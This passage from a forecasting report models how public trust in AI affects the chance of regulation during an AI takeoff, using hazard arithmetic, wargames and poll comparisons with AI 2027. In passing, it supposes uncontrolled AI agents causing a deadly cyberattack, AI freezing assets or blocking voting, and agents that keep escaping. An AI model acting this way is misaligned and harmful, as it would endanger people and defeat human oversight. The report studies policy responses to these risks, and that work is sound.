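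A forecaster can test for this kind of lasting damage without building the whole model. They can add a rule to the simple trust equation that lowers the usual level *U* by ten points if trust stays below some threshold for six months, then run the scenario many times with accidents on random dates. If the results fall into two separate groups, the forecaster should report both, because an average would describe a future that hardly ever happens.

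### Asking experts for conditional probabilities

Experts can also estimate the links directly. Suppose they put a 40% chance on a fatal AI accident before the scenario's decisive date. They think trust would fall sharply with a probability of 50% after an accident and 10% without one. They then estimate the chance of a binding rule in each of four cases:

| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of a rule |
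|---|---|---|
| Accident, and trust falls | 20% | 40% |
| Accident, but trust holds | 20% | 25% |
| No accident, but trust falls | 6% | 20% |
| Neither | 54% | 10% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives a 20% chance of a rule. If trust never fell, the chance would be 16%, so the loss of trust adds about four percentage points. A forecaster who looked only at the chance of a rule after trust falls would estimate a larger effect, because most falls follow an accident that also alarms officials.

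The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to choose which forecasting questions to ask. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate. A question scored well only if the event had a realistic chance of happening and would change their estimate substantially. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

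The method takes a lot of work, and eight forecasters are too few for precise numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute expects one or two questions per interview would usually be more efficient.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to interpret. For example, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freezing many people's assets or keeping them from voting. A reader objected that such a warning might lower the risk by making politicians and the public take AI seriously. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of their studies, with many similar participants, the most concerned group thought extinction less likely after disasters that killed many people, mostly because of the response these would provoke.

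The experts' answers combined what a disaster reveals about AI with what it causes people to do. Questions about trust have the same flaw, because a collapse in trust also implies that something terrible has happened. To isolate the effect of trust, the forecaster should describe one accident in detail and change only the public's reaction. For example, the forecaster could estimate how likely a rule is if people blame the company, and how likely it is if they blame foreign hackers.

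Long chains of steps are another hazard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes sceptics' complaint that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If six steps each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, the chance of all six happening is 26%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but argues that analysts don't have to express it as a probability. In a model of trust, a range of 5% to 40% may be more useful than a single estimate of 20% if it better reflects the analyst's uncertainty.

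### Giving the public a player

Wargames are useful at an earlier stage, when nobody knows which links matter. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) recommend them for such policy problems in *Infinite Potential*. In their two-hour exercise for the research organisation RAND, senior US officials face a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND held 52 runs of nine such scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven.

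Nobody in the Los Angeles exercise plays the public, but players in two of the four runs asked how people would react. At first they wanted to prevent a panic that might interfere with their plans, and later they wondered what people might do to protect themselves from the AI. Smith and colleagues concluded that officials would need a way to track the public's mood and sense of the threat. Public opinion wasn't a major issue in the other two runs, which might mean that it wouldn't matter in the first week of a crisis, or that officials forget about it when nobody represents the public.

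Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, has the same gap, because its teams play governments and AI companies but not voters. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over nearly four years. Government policy was usually slow and reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term strategy. Both findings concern how politicians respond to events and voters.

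The public would be easy to add to a takeoff simulation. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game in which a dozen people act out a takeoff at the speed of *AI 2027*, with each half-hour round covering a few months. One person plays the entire AI safety community, and Adler plays the AI, whose values depend on a dice roll. Another player could represent the public. That player should learn only what ordinary people would know, so they wouldn't hear about a secret model until someone leaked it. After each round, the player would announce an approval rating and the issues people care about, and a dice roll could add random error to the rating, like the error in a real poll. Two or three players would be better than one, because one person would find it hard to represent a public that is angry about layoffs and delighted with a chatbot at the same time.

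A game like this can reveal that a president ignores protests until an election is near, or that a company answers distrust by becoming more secretive. The results don't give a reliable probability, though. If three of four groups decide to pause AI development, the 95% interval for the true chance of a pause runs from about 19% to 99%. The players are also usually experts, who may misjudge what everyone else would do.

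Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games between models cannot replace wargames, which exist to study how people think. Lai and colleagues likewise see language-model simulations as a way to test a model's sensitivity and generate hypotheses, which researchers must then check against real people.

### Choosing a method

Expert probabilities are enough when a scenario depends on one event and one decision, like the leaked memo and the committee vote in *AI 2027*. The vote comes so soon after the leak that a recovery rate for trust would add nothing. Equations are worth using when shocks repeat and their effects overlap. If an incident either happens or doesn't in each month of a two-year takeoff, there are more than 16 million possible sequences, and no expert can judge them all. A game is enough when the aim is to find what the scenario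 has left out or to let officials practise.

The methods also work well in sequence. A game might show that officials react to polls about blame more than to polls about trust, so the forecaster would add blame to the equations. Experts can then supply the missing numbers, an approach that *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends partly because people find it easier to correct a flawed model than to build their own. Since *r* would mean little to most of them, the forecaster can instead ask how much of a 15-point loss of trust would remain after six months. If they say eight points, *r* is about 0.1.

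## Running a scenario and checking it against the record

A scenario with one incident and one decision is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a major AI incident happens on the first day of a takeoff, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a binding rule takes effect before the takeoff ends. The forecaster can use a simpler form of the earlier hazard equation, with trust and salience combined into one number. Here the hazard is the monthly chance that the government decides on a rule.

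Every parameter is a round number assumed to illustrate how the model behaves, and none is an estimate for a real country.

| Assumed parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the slow takeoff | 36 months |
| Length of the fast takeoff | 6 months |
| Monthly hazard if trust doesn't respond | 1% |
| Extra hazard in the first month after the incident | 4 percentage points |
| Share of the extra hazard that survives each month | 90% |
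| Policy lag for a law | 12 months |
| Policy lag for executive action | 1 month |

The forecaster runs the scenario three times. With trust as a fixed input, the hazard stays at 1%. With responsive trust, the hazard starts at 5% and the extra four percentage points shrink by a tenth each month, a half-life of 6.6 months. With a permanent shock, the hazard stays at 5%.

### The arithmetic

A law that takes 12 months to bind must pass within the first 24 months of the slow takeoff. With fixed trust, the chance that it does is 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 1 − 0.786, or 21%. With a permanent shock, it is 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 1 − 0.292, or 71%.

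With responsive trust, the hazard is 5% in the first month, 4.6% in the second, 4.24% in the third and 1.35% by the twenty-fourth. The chance of no decision is therefore

0.95 × 0.954 × 0.9576 × … × 0.9865 = 0.539,

so the chance of a law in time is 46%. Congress passes it within the first year in 34 of those 46 cases.

In the fast takeoff, no law can bind in time, because the lag is twice as long as the takeoff. An executive order can, if it comes within five months. The chance of that is 5% (1 − 0.99⁵) with fixed trust and 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with a permanent shock. With responsive trust, the first five factors above multiply to 0.804, so the chance is 20% (1 − 0.804).

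| | Fixed trust | Responsive trust | Permanent shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month takeoff, law | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| 6-month takeoff, law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6-month takeoff, executive action | 5% | 20% | 23% |

The lag in these runs starts when the government decides, so it is narrower than the policy lag in the rest of the report. The hazard already accounts for the wait before the decision. A forecaster who entered the 17 months between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Oil Pollution Act as the lag would count that wait twice.

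The assumed incident is also very large. Under the earlier guesses, the hazard doubles for every 10 points of extra salience or 20 points of lost trust. A fivefold rise would require both a 15-point fall in trust and a 16-point rise in salience, or about that, which is far more than the hacks of summer 2026 produced. If the incident adds one point to the hazard instead of four, the chance of a law in the slow takeoff is 28%, only seven points higher than with fixed trust.

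### How much of the response is due to trust

Part of the extra hazard comes from the incident's direct effect on officials, so trust doesn't explain the whole gap between 21% and 46%.

If public opinion explains 30% of the extra hazard, as guessed earlier for the Super Intelligence Force, 2.8 of the four points would appear even with trust fixed. Rerunning the slow takeoff with a hazard of 1% plus a fading 2.8% gives a probability of 40%, so trust adds six percentage points instead of 25. For an executive order in the fast takeoff, public opinion might explain 10% of the extra hazard. The comparison run gives 18%, so trust adds one to two percentage points.

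### Varying the half-life and the lag

The next table gives the chance of a law in time during the 36-month takeoff.

| Half-life of the extra hazard | 6-month lag | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra hazard | 26% | 21% | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 months | 36% | 32% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| 6.6 months | 50% | 46% | 41% | 34% | 22% |
| 24 months | 68% | 62% | 54% | 42% | 25% |
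| Permanent | 79% | 71% | 60% | 46% | 26% |

Proportional changes in the half-life and the lag affect the result about equally. Starting from 46%, halving or doubling the half-life gives 37% or 56%, a range of 19 points. Halving or doubling the lag gives 50% or 34%, a range of 16 points.

But the forecaster knows much less about the half-life than about the lag. The estimates for accidents ranged from one month to no recovery, whereas legislators usually write a law's starting date into the bill. Across the plausible values, the half-life therefore matters more in a slow takeoff. It matters little when the lag is nearly as long as the takeoff, because only the first few months after the incident count.

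In a fast takeoff, the lag matters more. Changing the half-life from two months to infinity raises the chance of timely executive action from 15% to 23%. Lengthening the lag from one month to three cuts it from 20% to 13%, and a six-month lag cuts it to zero.

The date of the incident matters too. If it happens a year into the slow takeoff, the chance of a law in time falls from 46% to 41%. If it happens after two years, the public's reaction can't produce a law in time, and the chance goes back to 21%.

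### A run in which benefits raise trust

Takeoff could also bring things people like, such as cheap medical care or a dividend. If these benefits added 20 points to trust in AI companies six months after the incident, the hazard would halve under the earlier guess.

The first six months are unchanged, with a 0.777 chance of no decision. Over the next 18 months the hazard is half what it would have been, which makes the chance of no decision 0.834. The chance of no decision over the full two years is the product, 0.648, so the chance of a law in time falls from 46% to 35%. A 20-point gain in trust is a generous assumption, since only 24% of Americans trusted AI company leaders to begin with. The chance of a law in time is 40% if the gain is 10 points, or if a 20-point gain comes a year after the incident. In the fast takeoff, the benefits come too late to change anything.

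This run assumes that people who enjoy the benefits credit the companies for them. If they credit the government instead, they may be more willing to let it regulate, which could raise the hazard of regulation. A lower chance of regulation isn't necessarily good, as the race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates.

### Does public concern fade this way?

These runs show only what the assumptions imply. One assumption is that a shock fades by a constant fraction each month, and Gallup's monthly table of what people name as the country's most important problem allows a small test of it.

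The one-month half-life for salience came from immigration, so a fair test needs a different issue. War in the Middle East reached 8% in April 2026. Assuming that half-life and a usual level of 0.5%, the model makes these predictions:

| | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Actual | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

The model predicts the right direction until July, then fails because the war went on and concern rose again. Its average error is 2.9 points, barely better than the 3.2 points from assuming that concern would stay at 8%. A single half-life may suit an incident that ends, but for a problem that keeps making news, such as agents that keep escaping, the forecaster has to add each new shock. The forecast of public concern then can't be more accurate than the forecast of events.

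### What forecasters expected in 2025

Forecasters have also predicted public concern about AI directly. In a survey on AI's progress during 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. According to the research group Epoch AI, the median answer from 421 forecasters was 2%. The actual share was 0.625%.

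The error in the expected change was larger than the error in the level. The share was around 0.4% in late 2024, so forecasters expected a rise of about 1.6 points, but it rose by about 0.2. The actual rise may have been even smaller. Gallup (2026) recorded 1% in December 2025 and less than 0.5% in November. If September and October were also below 0.5%, counting September, October and November as 0.5% each gives a four-month average of exactly 0.625%, but the true shares for those months could have been lower.

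The forecasters' median prediction for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. AI became as capable as they expected and far more commercially successful, but the public still didn't put it at the top of its worries. Some of the forecasters who gave figures above 5% had expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of attention.

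The choice of forecasters may explain part of the error. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. People who think about AI a lot may overestimate how much others do. Epoch AI also suspects that many forecasters simply chose a small round number.

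Forecasters on the website Metaculus came closer. Their estimate in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was 1.15%, although they could keep updating it as new polls came out. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the AI Futures Project staff who shared their forecasts also did particularly well on salience compared with other forecasters. The same team, which wrote *AI 2027*, later called salience that scenario's biggest predictive error, so a forecaster can be cautious about next year's poll and still write a scenario in which the public reacts too strongly.

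### How the forecasts for 2026 stand

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published a median forecast of 2% for the same Gallup question in December 2026, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more. The latest reading, for September, was 1%, at the low end of that range. Cotra's forecast of salience the year before had also been somewhat too high.

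December's poll alone may be too imprecise to test the scenario well. Gallup's four-point margin of error for 1,200 people implies a design effect of about two. For a share near 1%, the margin is then about 0.8 points, so it is hard to tell 1% from 2% with one poll. Averaging the results from the last three months of the year would be a better test.

Cotra also forecast that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by four points, with a 20% chance of −10 or worse. In Navigator's polls, AI's net favourability was −9 in September and +1 in October. Both figures are above −10, but Cotra specified a poll with methods like those of the pollster David Shor, so neither can show whether the forecast was right.

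The 2026 AI Digest survey includes a question about whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In spring 2026, traders on a matching Manifold market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, put the chance of a negative result at about 86%, with −20 to −10 the most likely range. The year's last YouGov poll on the subject will determine the result. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their own lives and 53% expected more harm than good, a net of −19, but Quinnipiac is a different pollster and asked a narrower question.

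Some polls can't settle a forecast like this. YouGov (2026) asked people in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". Respondents could choose several words, and a cautious person may still expect AI to do more good than harm.

### The estimate for January 2028

Concern is much higher in the longer-range forecasts. In 2025, the estimate for January 2028 in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* was 19.3%. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%. The number of forecasters shown had also fallen, from 136 to 96, so the lower estimate may partly reflect who left.

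Even 11.7% would be remarkable, given that 13% of Gallup's respondents named inflation in September 2026, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. AI's share started at 1% and would have to double every four and a half months to join them within 16 months. Some Metaculus forecasters themselves noted that even the biggest issues get low scores, although people can name several, and that technology had stayed below 0.5% through years of rapid progress.

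The estimate could still be reasonable as an average of two very different futures. The figure might be 30% if AI causes a disaster or mass layoffs by then, and 3% if it doesn't. A one-in-three chance of the first gives an average of 12%. A modeller should therefore run the two cases separately instead of drawing a smooth line from 1% to 11.7%.

Metaculus' *Will at least 20% of respondents name "advancement of computers/technology"* (2024), which is about 2030, is less informative. The median in 2025 was 42%, but only eight people had answered.

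### Scoring AI 2027 on public opinion

*AI 2027* did well in its first year on many subjects other than public opinion. The forecasting company FutureSearch had thought the scenario farfetched and expected slower progress, partly because of government intervention. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions close to reality. But the 2025 survey shows that people who forecast the technology well can still misjudge public opinion, so forecasts of opinion need to be scored separately.

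The first event the scenario predicts is a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that early in the year up to 500 people, by the organisers' count, marched past the offices of three AI companies, and 200 marched on Virginia's capitol over data centres. On 20 October, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* brought together more than 20 groups, including a nurses' union, climate campaigners and the Women's March. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers one of its rallies.

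None of these events fulfils the prediction. The walkout was a set of local protests across the country, so even a large total wouldn't amount to 10,000 people in one city. The prediction could still come true by the end of December. Its stated cause, fear of losing jobs to AI, looks sounder, since Saad found a record level of that fear.

The scenario did worse on politics. Its late-2026 chapter has no midterm elections, and the protest has no consequences. In reality, opponents of data centres won nearly all the local votes, and the proposals in Congress became stronger. The State of AI Report came closer, predicting that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. Before the vote, the report scored this prediction as partly right. The local results have since given it more support, though the effect on races for governor is still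 unclear.

OpenBrain's net approval of −35 isn't due until July 2027. Anyone who plans to score it should choose a measure now, because the available ones disagree wildly:

| Measure | Net score |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, July 2027 | −35 |
| Americans' trust in AI company leaders, September 2026 | −50 |
| Favourability of AI, October 2026 | +1 |

The scenario's prediction of public opinion was too favourable on the first real measure and far too unfavourable on the second. The fairest test would be a favourability rating for whichever company leads the field next July. In October, 37% of people with an opinion of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, liked him. In the scenario, 29% of people with an opinion of OpenBrain approve of it. The two figures are fairly close, but Altman's is a rating of a person rather than a company.

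The most demanding prediction is that 20% of Americans will name AI as the top problem in October 2027. Starting from 1% in September 2026, the share would have to double every three months.

Predicted dates can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the public. At 75% of the scenario's pace, which is within the range Lifland and colleagues estimate, the events of late 2026 would happen around the middle of 2027, and the October 2027 leak in the summer of 2028. It is therefore worth scoring each prediction twice, once by its date and once by the event that is supposed to cause it. If an AI like Agent-3-mini goes on sale in 2028 and the public barely reacts, the model of opinion was wrong. But if no such AI exists by July 2027, the prediction about approval hasn't been properly tested.

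### A checklist of errors

These four errors are easy to make in a trust model, and each leaves signs that a reader can find in the finished scenario.

- A backlash arrives whenever the plot needs one. The sign is that similar events elsewhere in the story have no effect, or that the same angry public decides a vote in one ending and vanishes in the other, as in *AI 2027*. To check, list every layoff, leak and accident in order of date, hide the rest of the story, and apply one rule to all of them. If the rule produces a backlash in the wrong month, change the rule for every event or move the plot.

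- Trust declines and never reverses. Look for a line that only goes down, or a shock that still has its full effect years later without any reason. Real series turn around, and not always smoothly. In Gallup's table, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 86% in February 2009 to 51% that October, climbed back to 76% by August 2011, and was down to 11% in August 2019. A quick check is to run the model for two years without any incidents. If trust doesn't recover at all, the forecaster should be able to say why.

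- The model counts the same shock twice. An accident might raise the hazard directly and then raise it again through trust, with each estimate taken from data that already included both. A subtler sign is a chain of news stories about one hack, each entered as a new incident. Switch off the response of trust and run the scenario again. If the chance of a rule hardly falls, trust wasn't doing much of the work, and if it falls to the level of a quiet month, the model has left out frightened officials.

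- American opinion stands for the world's. The usual sign is a sentence about "the public" that doesn't name a country, often just before several governments sign a treaty. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 107 countries in which Americans named politics as their biggest problem. Only eight other countries put politics first, and the leading answer worldwide was the economy. The same AI layoffs might therefore feed a quarrel between parties in the United States and a demand for jobs elsewhere. Rerun the scenario with another country's starting values, such as the 81% of Singaporeans who trust their government to regulate AI, and see whether the treaty still has the same supporters.
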